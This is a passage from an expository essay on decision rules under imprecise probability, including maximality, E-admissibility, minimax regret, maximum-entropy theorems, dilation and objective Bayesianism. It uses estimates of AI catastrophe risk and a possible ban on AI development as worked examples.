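Some rules only eliminate acts and may leave several open. *Interval dominance* eliminates an act if its best expected result is worse than another act's worst expected result. *Maximality* eliminates an act only if some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. *E-admissibility* keeps the acts that are best under at least one distribution in the set. In the precaution problem, all three rules leave both acts open, because the precaution is better at 0.25 and worse at 0.001.

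The differences are clearer if the cost of the precaution can vary:

| Method | Choice at a cost of 0.1 | Highest cost at which it selects the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy value | precaution | 0.25 |
| Midpoint | precaution | 0.1255 |
| Geometric mean of odds | no precaution | about 0.018 |
| Worst-case | precaution | 0.25 |
| Best-case | no precaution | 0.001 |
| Hurwicz | precaution if α is above 0.40 | 0.001 + 0.249α |
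| Minimax regret | precaution | 0.1255 |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | both open | 0.001 (both acts stay open up to 0.25) |

Minimax regret always agrees with the midpoint when there are two acts and one yes-or-no question. The worst-case rule agrees with the maximum-entropy value here because the whole range lies below one half. The two differ for a range above one half, where the maximum-entropy value is the lowest probability in the range. The next section covers a theorem that links them more generally.

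### Adding a third act

Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two acts. They can differ when there are three. Suppose a partial precaution costs 0.06 and halves the loss from a catastrophe, for an expected loss of 0.06 + p/2. The full precaution is better than this if p is above 0.08, and no precaution is better if p is below 0.12. At every probability, at least one of them beats the partial precaution, so it is not E-admissible. But neither beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it. Minimax regret selects it, because its largest regret is 0.085, compared with 0.099 for the full precaution.

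In a similar example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and one of six bets pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. The worst-case rule selects that bet, although at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected payment. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20 and 80 per cent, gives an expected payment of 2.4 whatever the coin's bias. Troffaes treats this as an argument for E-admissibility over maximality. The partial precaution has the same weakness. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the full precaution and none has an expected loss of 0.05 + p/2, which is 0.01 lower than the partial precaution's for every value of p.

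Troffaes also proves that every best-case choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible act survives maximality, and every act that survives maximality survives interval dominance. A worst-case choice always survives maximality but may not be E-admissible. Evidence that narrows the credal set can shorten but never lengthen the list of acts that the eliminating rules leave open. The worst-case and best-case rules usually pick a single act even in complete ignorance.

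Of these rules, interval dominance eliminates the fewest policies but requires the least computation. With 20 policies, it requires calculating 40 lowest or highest expected values, compared with 380 for maximality, so an analyst can use it first to discard the clearly bad policies. Troffaes recommends imprecise methods when data are sparse or when rare events have large effects, but considers standard statistics just as good when data are plentiful and the decision is not critical.

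Minimax regret has a different problem: adding a third option can reverse its choice between the first two, even when it ranks the new option last. Suppose that a planner choosing between the full precaution and nothing could also speed up AI development, which would bring a certain gain of 0.1 but triple the probability of catastrophe. The expected loss from speeding up is 3p − 0.1. At p = 0.001 this is a gain of 0.097, so the largest regret from taking the precaution rises to 0.197. The largest regret from doing nothing is still 0.15, and the largest regret from speeding up is 0.55. The rule therefore switches from the precaution to doing nothing.

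The worst-case rule has trouble with decisions made in sequence, and Troffaes cites the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's argument against it on this point. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and an unrelated event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the event does not happen. The event's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Before the toss, the ticket has a chance of exactly 0.5 of paying out, so a worst-case decision maker would not sell it for 0.4. After the toss, whichever way the coin lands, the chance lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the same person would sell it for 0.4 and, if they foresaw this, would pay beforehand not to see the result.

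### When one number is enough

The rules above suit someone who can't say how plausible the different probabilities are. If the decision maker can put weights on the estimates, the case for using one number is strong. Let the estimates be pᵢ and the weights wᵢ, which sum to one, and suppose that an act has an expected loss of a + bp. The weighted average of its expected loss is

Σ wᵢ(a + bpᵢ) = a + b Σ wᵢpᵢ

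The expected loss depends on the experts' estimates only through their weighted mean. With equal weight on 0.001 and 0.25, the mean is 0.1255, and going without the precaution has an expected loss of 0.1255. The expected loss would be the same if both experts said exactly 0.1255. For a single choice of this kind, knowing how far the experts disagree could not change what the decision maker should do.

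People often reason about AI risk in this linear way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would be worth doing because it would save over eight million lives in expectation. If this means 0.1 percentage points, the benefit doesn't depend on the initial risk. If the work instead removed a thousandth of the existing risk, it would save about 8,000 lives in expectation at a risk of 0.001 and two million at 0.25. Weighting these two risks equally gives an expected benefit of about one million lives, the same as with a single estimate of 0.1255.

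The argument depends on the weights given to the estimates, and the only summary it supports is the weighted mean. With just the two experts, the precaution is worth taking if the weight on 0.25 is more than about 0.40. The hypothetical panel of five in the first section had the same lowest and highest estimates, but with equal weights its mean is 0.075, which favours going without the precaution.

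It is harder to settle whether a decision maker has any good reason to choose particular weights. In an online exchange, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant would reduce a forecast of a 10 to 40 per cent chance of heavy rain to 25 per cent by giving the two ends equal weight. The other replies that this discards information, because the forecaster may have reasons for both ends and no way to weigh them against each other. He or she accepts equal weights for coins with unknown biases between 0.2 and 0.7, where nothing favours one bias over another. Estimates of AI risk are more like the rain forecast, because experts usually reach high and low figures by different arguments.

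### What the mean leaves out

A decision maker who can investigate before choosing needs to know more than the mean. Suppose the two estimates have equal weight and a study could show which is right. If the probability is 0.001, she goes without the precaution and has an expected loss of 0.001. If it is 0.25, she takes the precaution and loses 0.1. Her expected loss with the study is therefore 0.0505, compared with 0.1 if she chooses now, so the study is worth up to 0.0495. This is almost half the loss from taking the precaution, but a reader who sees only the mean of 0.1255 cannot work it out. If the experts had said 0.12 and 0.131, the mean would be the same but the study would be worth nothing, because she would take the precaution in either case.

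A less reliable study is worth less. If it identifies the right expert 80 per cent of the time, it is worth about 0.025. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result leaves the mean at 0.1006, just high enough to justify the precaution. (These figures assume that no catastrophe can happen during the study.)

The range alone does not give the value of the study either. A worst-case decision maker would pay nothing for the study, because in the worst case the risk turns out to be 0.25 and she takes the precaution anyway. Calculating the figure of 0.0495 requires both the separate estimates and their weights.

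The mean also fails when people face the same unknown risk repeatedly. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is either 0.001 or 0.25 in each of ten periods, with equal weight on the two, and that the periods are independent once the right figure is known. The chance of surviving all ten is

½(0.999¹⁰ + 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.52

Using the mean in every period gives a survival chance of 0.8745¹⁰, or about 0.26, which is half the correct figure. Over a hundred periods, the correct chance is 0.45, but using the mean gives about one in 670,000. The results differ because a world with the low risk stays fairly safe however long the exposure lasts, while using the mean applies a substantial risk in every period. A constant risk of 0.063 would give the right survival chance for ten periods but the wrong chance for a single period.

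Survival is also evidence about which estimate is right. After one period with neither the precaution nor a catastrophe, the mean falls from 0.1255 to 0.108, and after two it falls to 0.091. At that point, a precaution that costs 0.1 per period is no longer worth taking. Someone who kept only the 0.1255 figure would have no basis for this revision.

In other cases, using the mean understates the danger. In the first section's example of a catastrophe that requires two independent failures, weighting the two experts equally gives a probability of 0.13, but multiplying the mean chances of failure gives only 0.09. A precaution that costs a tenth as much as the loss it prevents would be worth taking at 0.13 but not at 0.09.

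### The dispute over maximality

When a decision maker has no weights, maximality is a natural extension of expected-value reasoning, but it often leaves the choice open. People who dispute whether that is acceptable have used a pause in AI development as an example. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) describes someone trying to judge whether working towards a pause would lower or raise existential risk. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up, but it might also come too early to help, or bind only the more careful developers. The person would say "lower" if forced to guess, but finds the guess arbitrary. For illustration, the probability that a pause lowers the risk might range from 0.45 to 0.65.

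Applying the rules requires an assumption about the stakes. If a pause would do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, supporting it has an expected value between −0.1 and 0.3. Opposing it has the opposite value, between −0.3 and 0.1, and doing nothing has a value of zero. Maximality permits all three options. The worst-case rule favours doing nothing, while the midpoint of 0.55 and minimax regret both favour supporting the pause.

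Critics object that maximality tests each option against one unfavourable probability and ignores how plausible that probability is. They argue that it in effect uses only the two ends of the range from 0.45 to 0.65. Most of the range favours the pause, and the person would need stronger evidence to think a pause harmful than to think it helpful, yet the verdict is the same as for someone who thinks the odds exactly even.

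The point about the ends is mathematically correct. Expected values are linear in the probability, so an act that is better at both ends of the range is better everywhere in between. The comparison with even odds is less accurate. Any new evidence, however slight, should sway somebody whose probability is exactly 0.5. DiGiovanni imagines an open letter in favour of a pause growing from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. This would sway a person at exactly even odds, but a person whose range runs from 0.45 to 0.65 would move the range up slightly and remain undecided.

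DiGiovanni also rejects averaging the range using weights on its members. If the range already describes everything the person believes, it is unclear what the weights would represent, and averaging would hide that the person has no good reason to choose those weights. A forced guess may be better than other precise guesses but still no better than suspending judgement. When maximality leaves several options open, people can still choose between them on grounds other than total consequences, such as moral duties.

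This reply implies that some research may be futile. DiGiovanni accepts this for a study of the tractable questions about a pause, if the remaining questions still leave the answer open. In the precaution problem, a study that raised the lower bound from 0.001 to 0.05 would rule out a fifth of the range without settling the decision. *The Learning Trap* uses simulated agents to argue that undecided agents are partly responsible for their own indecision. An agent that picked freely among its undecided options learned from the results and reduced those options from eleven to one, while an agent that kept to a default learned nothing and stayed undecided.

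Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, focuses on how abruptly the verdict can change under maximality. Suppose an act's expected value ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. Under maximality, the act is not preferred to doing nothing, because one outlying distribution is enough to block the preference. If a tiny piece of evidence then turns the tiny loss into a tiny gain, the act becomes fully preferred. In the precaution problem, likewise, raising the lower bound from 0.001 to 0.099 makes no difference under maximality, but raising it from 0.099 to 0.101 makes the precaution compulsory.

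The jump is awkward because the ends of a range are usually vague. DiGiovanni concedes that nothing decisively favours 0.45 over 0.42 as the lower end, but argues that a range with vague ends is still less arbitrary than a single number. To decide which distributions belong in the set, he suggests in his *AMA* (2026) setting probabilities much as a precise Bayesian would, and including all the candidates whenever choosing one seems arbitrary. Vinding thinks such vagueness calls for a rule whose verdicts change gradually, so that one act can be better than another to some degree. One could also ignore a small margin at each end of the range, but this replaces one arbitrary boundary with another. For the pause, a margin of less than 0.05 changes nothing and a slightly larger one settles the matter.

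A commenter on Vinding's essay defends maximality by questioning what "outlying" means. The commenter argues that a set contains several distributions because the evidence does not rank them, and that each is one admissible way of completing the person's beliefs. Counting how many favour an act, or asking how far one lies from the others, would then assume a measure over the set that the person does not have. Vinding replies that people who can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones can probably also make finer distinctions. So they disagree mostly about where the set comes from. The objection to maximality is stronger when the set is a panel's range, because the range leaves out how many experts gave each estimate.

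One gradual rule that Vinding considers ranks acts by the midpoints of their ranges of expected value. A judge of the essay competition that Vinding entered pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse this ranking. In Vinding's example, four probability distributions give act A the expected values 1, −1, −1 and −1, and act B the expected values 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 for A and −1 for B. Adding a background prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 changes them to −1 for A and 0 for B, although the difference between the acts stays the same under every distribution. Vinding answers that the reversal may be reasonable if people care about the range of total outcomes. The reversal cannot happen when the set is an interval of probabilities for one yes-or-no question, as in the precaution problem, because the midpoint of an act's expected values is then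 its expected value at the middle probability.

The Effective Altruism Forum held the competition in August 2026, inviting criticism of DiGiovanni's wider argument that people trying to improve the far future have no clear guide to action. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won with an essay that used third acts and mixtures of acts against the argument, and Vinding shared second place. The judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence about which side is right.

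## Theorems: when acting on the maximum-entropy distribution is safe

In the precaution problem, the worst-case rule and the maximum-entropy value of 0.25 led to the same choice whatever the precaution cost. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, proved a theorem that explains why. Acting on the maximum-entropy distribution amounts to following the worst-case rule, provided that the entropy is the one defined by the decision's losses. Shannon entropy is the one for forecasts scored by the logarithmic rule. Most policy decisions have a different entropy, and for some of them, maximizing Shannon entropy leads to an act whose worst-case expected loss is higher than necessary.

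### The game against Nature

The theorem treats a decision as a game. A decision maker picks an act a, a second player called Nature picks a distribution P from the credal set, and the decision maker incurs the act's expected loss under P, written L(P, a). The game is only a way of finding the act whose worst expected loss is smallest. Nature is not a real opponent and does not react to the decision maker's choice.

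Suppose that the decision maker can see P before she acts. She takes the best act for P and pays

H(P) = min L(P, a), where the minimum is over all acts a

Grünwald and Dawid call H, the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can achieve when she knows P, the *generalised entropy* of P for that decision. If she sees P before acting, she can keep her expected loss to at most the highest value of H in the credal set. If she has to act first, she may face her act's highest expected loss over the set, which the worst-case rule makes as small as possible. That minimum is never below the highest value of H, and the theorem gives conditions under which the two are equal. Under those conditions, some act that is best against the highest-entropy distribution has no higher expected loss under any other member of the set, so it is a worst-case choice.

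If the act is a forecast and the loss is logarithmic, H is Shannon entropy, and the only worst-case forecast is the maximum-entropy representative. For example, Walley's forecaster reports 0.25 for the range from 0.001 to 0.25. Flemming Topsøe described the logarithmic case in 1979, but his result attracted little attention. Grünwald and Dawid's main contribution was to extend it to other losses.

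For a finite list of outcomes and a bounded loss, the theorem requires that the credal set be closed and convex, and that the decision maker be free to randomise, meaning to choose between acts by lottery. If there are infinitely many acts, it also requires a further technical condition. The logarithmic loss is unbounded, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite loss, but Grünwald and Dawid show that the result still holds for it under very general conditions.

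Convexity matters in practice because a panel's opinions may be a few separate numbers. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives the example of a probability that is either 0.1 or 0.95. The entropy is higher at 0.1, but reporting 0.1 when the right figure is 0.95 has an expected penalty of 3.16 bits, whereas reporting 0.5 has an expected penalty of 1 bit whichever figure is right. If the values between 0.1 and 0.95 are also allowed, the theorem applies again, and the highest-entropy value is 0.5. For opinions of 0.001 and 0.25, allowing the values in between makes no difference, because 0.25 has the highest entropy either way.

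The theorem justifies maximising entropy only if you already accept the worst-case rule. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should, and they warn that the known conflicts between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also apply to their generalised version. Even a forecaster who is scored with logarithmic penalties might prefer to limit her largest regret. For the range from 0.001 to 0.25, she would then report about 0.097, and her regret would never exceed 0.14 bits. If she reported the maximum-entropy value of 0.25, her regret could reach 0.41 bits.

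### Each decision has its own entropy

For a yes-or-no question, the theorem can be shown on a graph with the probability of catastrophe, p, on the horizontal axis and expected loss on the vertical axis. Each act is a straight line, and H is the height of the lowest line at each value of p. The graph of H can therefore have straight or curved pieces, but it never bends upwards. Under the theorem, the decision maker should act on the value of p within the range where H is highest.

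Several common losses have an entropy, meaning the lowest expected loss achievable at a given probability p, that peaks at one half. For the Brier score, which penalises squared error, it is 2p(1 − p). For someone who only has to guess whether the event will happen, and loses 1 for a wrong guess, it is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Both rise from 0.001 to 0.25, so both are highest at 0.25 within that range, as Shannon entropy is. The same holds for any loss that treats the two outcomes alike, so on a yes-or-no question this symmetry matters more than the logarithm in Shannon's formula.

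With more outcomes, even familiar losses can have very different maximum-entropy distributions. When the act is estimating a quantity and the loss is squared error, the entropy is the variance. Suppose the harm from some accident is 0, 1 or 10, and nothing is known about the probabilities. Shannon entropy is highest when each outcome has probability one third, which gives a mean of 3.67. The variance is highest when 0 and 10 each have probability one half, which gives a mean of 5. The squared error is at most 25 for an estimate of 5, but can reach about 40 for an estimate of 3.67.

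In the precaution problem, where taking the precaution incurs a loss of 0.1, H is the smaller of p and 0.1. It rises until p reaches 0.1 and is flat from there to 0.25. H is therefore at its maximum at 0.25, the probability in the range with the highest Shannon entropy, and the best act there, taking the precaution, minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

This suggests a quick test for any range below one half, where the Shannon choice is the upper end. If the act that is best at the upper end loses at least as much when a catastrophe happens as when none does, its expected loss is highest at that end, and it is a worst-case choice. Both acts in the precaution problem pass this test, but an act that does the most harm when there was never any danger fails it.

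### A ban that may turn out to be unnecessary

Suppose a government can ban a certain kind of AI development, and let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the ban. A catastrophe is a loss of 1, so the expected loss without the ban is p. The ban prevents the catastrophe, but if there would have been none, it forfeits benefits worth 0.3. If there would have been one, the ban forfeits nothing, because those benefits would have been lost anyway. The expected loss with the ban is therefore 0.3(1 − p).

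| Act | p = 0.001 | p = 0.1255 | p = 0.25 | Highest in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.2997 | 0.262 | 0.225 | 0.2997 |
| No ban | 0.001 | 0.1255 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ban with probability 0.769 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

A government that acts on the Shannon value of 0.25 imposes the ban and expects to lose 0.225, but its expected loss could be as high as 0.2997 if p is at the bottom of the range. Without a ban, the expected loss never exceeds 0.25, so not banning minimises the worst-case expected loss among acts that do not involve a lottery. A government that acts on the midpoint or the geometric mean of odds would also not ban, because both are below 0.3/1.3, or about 0.231, and banning is better only above that value.

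Acting on the highest probability of catastrophe isn't cautious here, because leaving development alone is worst at the high end of the range, while a ban is worst at the low end. This conflict arises whenever an unnecessary ban would forfeit between about 0.25 and 0.33, not just at 0.3.

The entropy for this problem is the smaller of p and 0.3(1 − p), which peaks where the two are equal, at p ≈ 0.231. The two acts are equally good at that probability, so a government can't decide what to do from the location of the peak alone. Grünwald and Dawid point out the same difficulty in guessing the toss of a coin of unknown bias. Entropy is highest when the probability of heads is one half, where every way of guessing is equally good on average, but only guessing by tossing a fair coin limits the worst-case chance of a wrong guess to one half.

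For the ban, the worst-case lottery is to ban with a probability of 1/1.3, or 0.769. Its expected loss is 0.769 × 0.3(1 − p) + 0.231p. The terms in p cancel, leaving 0.231 at every point in the range, which is 0.019 lower than the best guarantee without a lottery. Few people would accept a national policy decided by lottery, and once the result is drawn, the government's worst expected loss is again 0.25 or 0.2997. A partial ban with 76.9 per cent of the full ban's costs and protection would have the same expected loss as the lottery, but the costs and protection of real restrictions may not scale in proportion.

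### Where the logarithm is the real loss

Maximizing Shannon entropy gives the right answer directly when the decision maker's actual loss is the logarithmic penalty. In data compression, −log₂ Q(x) is in effect the number of bits that a code designed for distribution Q uses to record outcome x. The maximum-entropy distribution gives the code with the shortest guaranteed average length.

Acting on the maximum-entropy distribution is also safe in repeated betting. Grünwald explains that a gambler who reinvests everything after each round does best in the long run by maximising the expected logarithm of her capital. Suppose an event has a chance between 0.001 and 0.25 in each round, and winning tickets for or against it pay double the stake. If she puts a quarter of her capital on the event and the rest against it, as the Shannon value implies, her capital grows in the long run by at least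 14 per cent a round. Stakes based on the midpoint guarantee only about 8 per cent. A government considering a ban does not have a series of rounds in which to reinvest.

Machine-learning researchers still use the theorem. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) reduce a classifier's credal sets to single distributions in settings where large losses matter most. With the logarithmic or Brier loss and no extra weight on large losses, their rule picks the member with the highest generalised entropy. Usually, though, they weight large losses more heavily by minimising the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. The best report can then differ from the right probabilities even when these are known exactly. In one of their examples, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best report is about 0.61 and 0.39.

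The theorem's guarantee therefore covers expected losses, not the loss that actually occurs. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome, however improbable, would choose the ban over no ban, because the loss from the ban can never exceed 0.3.

Two other recent works build on generalised entropy. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) extends the game to an entropy defined on matrices, where different losses again give different entropies. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) use generalised entropy to score forecasts that are sets of distributions, and warn of pitfalls in choosing the loss.

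### Acts that the maximum-entropy choice drops

Somebody who rejects the worst-case rule may still want an act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 1994) points out that the maximum-entropy choice always meets this standard, called E-admissibility, because the maximum-entropy distribution belongs to the set. But other acts may also be E-admissible, and one of them may be best under the correct distribution. In the ban problem, acting on 0.25 rules out leaving development alone, although that is the better act at every probability below 0.231, and so across 92 per cent of the range.

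The maximum-entropy distribution can lie far from the centre of the credal set, so it may not be close to the right distribution. Pittarelli measures its distance from the centre as a fraction of the distance from the centre to the farthest member. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9, B has a probability of 0.1, and nothing is known about how they are related. The probability that both happen can be anything from 0 to 0.1, with a centre of 0.05. Maximising entropy treats A and B as independent, which gives 0.09, or 80 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge.

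This is the form of many arguments about AI risk, where A might be that developers build a certain kind of system and B that such a system could escape human control. If each probability were 0.5 instead, as with the two safeguards in an earlier example, the range would run from 0 to 0.5 and independence would give its centre, 0.25. Averaged evenly over all pairs of probabilities, independence gives a value one third of the way from the centre of the range to its edge. A member picked at random from the set would be halfway out on average, so the entropy choice does somewhat better than chance but is not reliably central.

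A theorem by the physicist Edwin Jaynes underlies a classic argument that the maximum-entropy distribution should be very close to the right one. Pittarelli notes that the argument requires the probabilities to be observed frequencies, all sequences of observations to be equally likely beforehand, and the number of observations to be infinite. None of these conditions holds for a forecast of a unique catastrophe.

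Pittarelli's own advice is to narrow the range only as far as the decision requires. In his example, someone should go to the beach if the chance of rain is below 0.5 and stay at home if it is above. At the start the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. A rule about temperature narrows it to between 0.35 and 0.6, which does not settle the decision because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5. A rule about air pressure and humidity then puts it between 0.55 and 0.95, so the person stays at home without choosing a single number. He concludes that computing a point estimate for such a decision is "neither necessary nor wise". That is too strong when time runs out while several acts are still open. He allows that the person must then use some other criterion, which could be the midpoint of the range.

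Maximum entropy can also create unintended connections in models with several steps. Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, considers a man whose burglar alarm may sound, after which his daughter may phone him. He knows only the probability that she phones if she hears the alarm. If that probability is 0.5, maximum entropy sets the chance that a burglary triggers the alarm at one half. If he learns that she is certain to phone, that chance falls to one third, although he has learned nothing about the alarm. Lukasiewicz avoids this by working through the model in causal order, maximising entropy one step at a time and keeping the earlier results fixed. An analyst who uses maximum entropy to fill gaps in a chain of AI risk estimates would need the same precaution.

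### Safe probability

In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) accepts that a distribution may be wrong and works out which tasks it can still be used for. A distribution is *safe* for a task if the results are, on average, as good as it predicts under every member of the credal set. His definitions form a hierarchy, from distributions reliable for every task down to those reliable for a single task in a weak sense.

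In the ban problem, 0.25 is not safe for judging the ban. The expected loss is 0.225 at that probability, but ranges from 0.225 to 0.2997 across the set. Nor is 0.25 strictly safe for judging the absence of a ban, where the predicted loss is 0.25 and the range is 0.001 to 0.25, though here the prediction can only be too high. It is safe for judging the lottery, whose expected loss is 0.231 under every member of the set. Every other probability is safe for judging the lottery too, but someone acting on any probability except 0.231 would not choose it.

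More generally, if an act does better in one outcome than in the other, its expected loss varies across the probabilities in a range. On a yes-or-no question where the range contains more than one probability, a single number can therefore be strictly safe only for acts with the same loss in both outcomes, such as the precaution, whose loss is 0.1 either way. Grünwald and Dawid's theorem gives a weaker guarantee for the act it pairs with the highest-entropy distribution: across the range, the act's expected loss may be lower than it is under that distribution, but never higher.

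A safe prediction may still be useless. Grünwald mentions a Dutch weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. It rains on about half the days in the Netherlands, so the forecasts are accurate on average but do not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. He left the link between safety and worst-case choice for later work. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) supplies one such link by showing that acting as if forecasts were true is worst-case optimal if they are guaranteed to satisfy decision calibration, a much weaker condition than full calibration. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no track record that could establish either kind of calibration.

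Grünwald imagines every statistical analysis coming with a statement of the inferences for which it is safe. He concedes that his theory is too complicated for that at present. But for the ban problem, the statement would simply be that 0.25 is an upper limit on the expected loss from not banning and is not safe for estimating the loss from a ban.

### Dilation

Acting on a single number can sometimes work better than using the whole credal set. In Grünwald's example, an event has a known probability of 0.9, and a signal may or may not appear. The signal may be correlated with the event, but nobody knows in which direction or how strongly. The credal set therefore contains every joint distribution of the event and the signal that gives the event a probability of 0.9.

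If the signal appears, a decision maker following the standard theory of imprecise probability updates each member of the set separately. Under one member, the signal appears only when the event fails, which is a tenth of the time, so the event's probability drops to 0. Under another, the signal appears only when the event happens, so the probability rises to 1. The range is now 0 to 1. If the signal does not appear, the same argument gives the same range. The range therefore widens whatever the decision maker observes, which statisticians call *dilation*. Seidenfeld's ticket in the previous section is a milder case, since its chance of paying out went from exactly 0.5 to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

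Dilation can increase expected loss. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) analyses a decision maker who has to guess whether the event will happen and loses 1 if she is wrong. If she ignores the signal and guesses that the event will happen, her expected loss is 0.1 under every member of the set. If she updates to the range from 0 to 1 and applies the worst-case rule, she tosses a coin and her expected loss is 0.5. Similarly, a doctor who cannot tell flu from tuberculosis might learn the patient's address. The address may well be relevant, but a doctor who does not know how it relates to the disease usually ignores it.

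Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the signal is worst-case optimal if the set contains every joint distribution consistent with the known probability, the decision maker assigns no weights to those distributions, and the loss does not depend on the signal. Under these conditions, the figure of 0.9 is safe in Grünwald's sense. It stops being safe if, for example, the stakes are higher when the signal appears, because the errors may occur in exactly those cases.

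If nobody understood how a safety evaluation related to catastrophe, it would be a signal of this kind, and either result could widen a panel's probability range to the full 0 to 1. But people usually know something about the connection, such as that a failed evaluation is not reassuring. That knowledge shrinks the set of possible distributions, so ignoring the result may no longer be the best policy.

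Putting even weights on the unknown connections prevents dilation, but Grünwald and Halpern show that it can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the signal when there are very few observations. In another of their examples, the event has a known probability of one third. After one past case in which the signal and the event occurred together, a decision maker with even weights raises the event's probability to 0.4 when she next sees the signal.

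Whether dilation occurs depends partly on the method of updating. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) stresses that an imprecise model requires choosing among several updating rules, and that this choice assumes something about how the missing information arose. It also matters when the decision maker applies the worst-case rule. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that when beliefs form a set, the best plan made before an observation generally differs from the best act chosen after it. The two coincide when there is a single prior distribution.

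The Monty Hall problem shows how a convenient assumption can be safe to act on even if it is false. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, and nobody knows how he chooses between them. Depending on how he chooses, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is between 0 and one half. Most solutions assume that he tosses a fair coin, which gives one third. That assumption may be false, but a contestant who plans to switch wins two thirds of the time however the host chooses, the same rate as if he did toss a fair coin.

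### How the outcomes are divided

Dividing the alternatives to catastrophe into more outcomes lowers the maximum-entropy probability of catastrophe, whereas dividing catastrophe into two kinds raised it in the first section. With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the running range gives 0.25. If the analyst divides "no catastrophe" into four scenarios and knows nothing about their relative likelihood, entropy is highest when all five outcomes are equally likely, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.20. With nine scenarios besides catastrophe, it is 0.10. A fine enough division would lower it to 0.001. A government that acts on the maximum-entropy value would therefore impose the ban if the analyst used two outcomes, but not if the analyst used five.

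Other point summaries have the same weakness:

| Point summary | 2 outcomes | 5 outcomes | 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy representative | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Midpoint of the catastrophe range | 0.1255 | 0.1255 | 0.1255 |
| Centroid | 0.1255 | 0.108 | 0.083 |
| Intersection probability | 0.1255 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| Pignistic probability | 0.1255 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

The midpoint does not move, because it uses only the two bounds for catastrophe.

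These results are consistent with Grünwald and Dawid's theorem. Forecasting which of ten scenarios will occur is a different game, with different penalties, from forecasting only whether there will be a catastrophe. Each answer is worst-case optimal in its own game, and it is a mistake to use the answer from one game in another.

In his 2000 paper, Grünwald bases a reply to the objection on this point. He proposes assigning equal prior probabilities only to the values of the quantities that the evidence is about. The analyst may then use the maximum-entropy distribution for any question that those quantities settle, but should not use it for others.

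The evidence in the running example is about whether there is a catastrophe, which has two possible values, so Grünwald's procedure gives 0.25 however finely anyone divides the scenarios without a catastrophe. It can't answer which of those scenarios will occur. The procedure removes the arbitrariness as long as everyone agrees on what the evidence is about. If half the panel had estimated the chances of five separate scenarios, the procedure would have a different starting point.

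A stable answer can still be wrong. Grünwald grades uses of maximum entropy, from those guaranteed to be correct to those that are ill-defined because the answer changes with how the problem is described. A use is guaranteed to be correct only if every distribution in the set gives the same answer, in which case the analyst hardly needs maximum entropy. The value 0.25 is well-defined under his procedure, but it is still a guess because the distributions in the set give different probabilities of catastrophe.

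Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, show that the problem extends well beyond maximum entropy. They prove that if a method ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers however the situation is described, it can do essentially nothing except deduce what follows from the premises. If an analyst's only premise is that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.001 and 0.25, such a method returns that same range. Any method that narrows it must either restrict the permitted descriptions, as Grünwald's does, or let irrelevant details affect the answer.

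## Philosophical arguments for and against settling on one number

Halpern and Koller's theorem implies that any method of narrowing a probability range has to add something to the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person has to narrow the range. Some hold that a person's degree of belief should always be a single number. A weaker claim is that anyone who has to act must make a definite choice, which she can do while her belief remains a range. Many arguments for the first claim support only the second.

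### Williamson's case for the least extreme value

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends *objective Bayesianism*, which holds that evidence should settle how strongly a person believes something, leaving as little as possible to personal taste. *Invariant Equivocation* (Landes and Masterton, 2016) sets out his three rules. Degrees of belief should be probabilities. They should fit the evidence about physical chances, so if the evidence confines a chance to some range, the belief should lie in that range. They should also be no more extreme than the evidence requires, which usually means choosing the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy. For the range from 0.001 to 0.25, the third rule selects 0.25.

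In a 2007 paper, Williamson asked why anyone should go beyond the second rule. The philosopher Henry Kyburg had stopped there, holding that known frequencies limit rational belief to an interval but don't single out any value inside it. The arguments for going further are based on objectivity, efficiency and caution.

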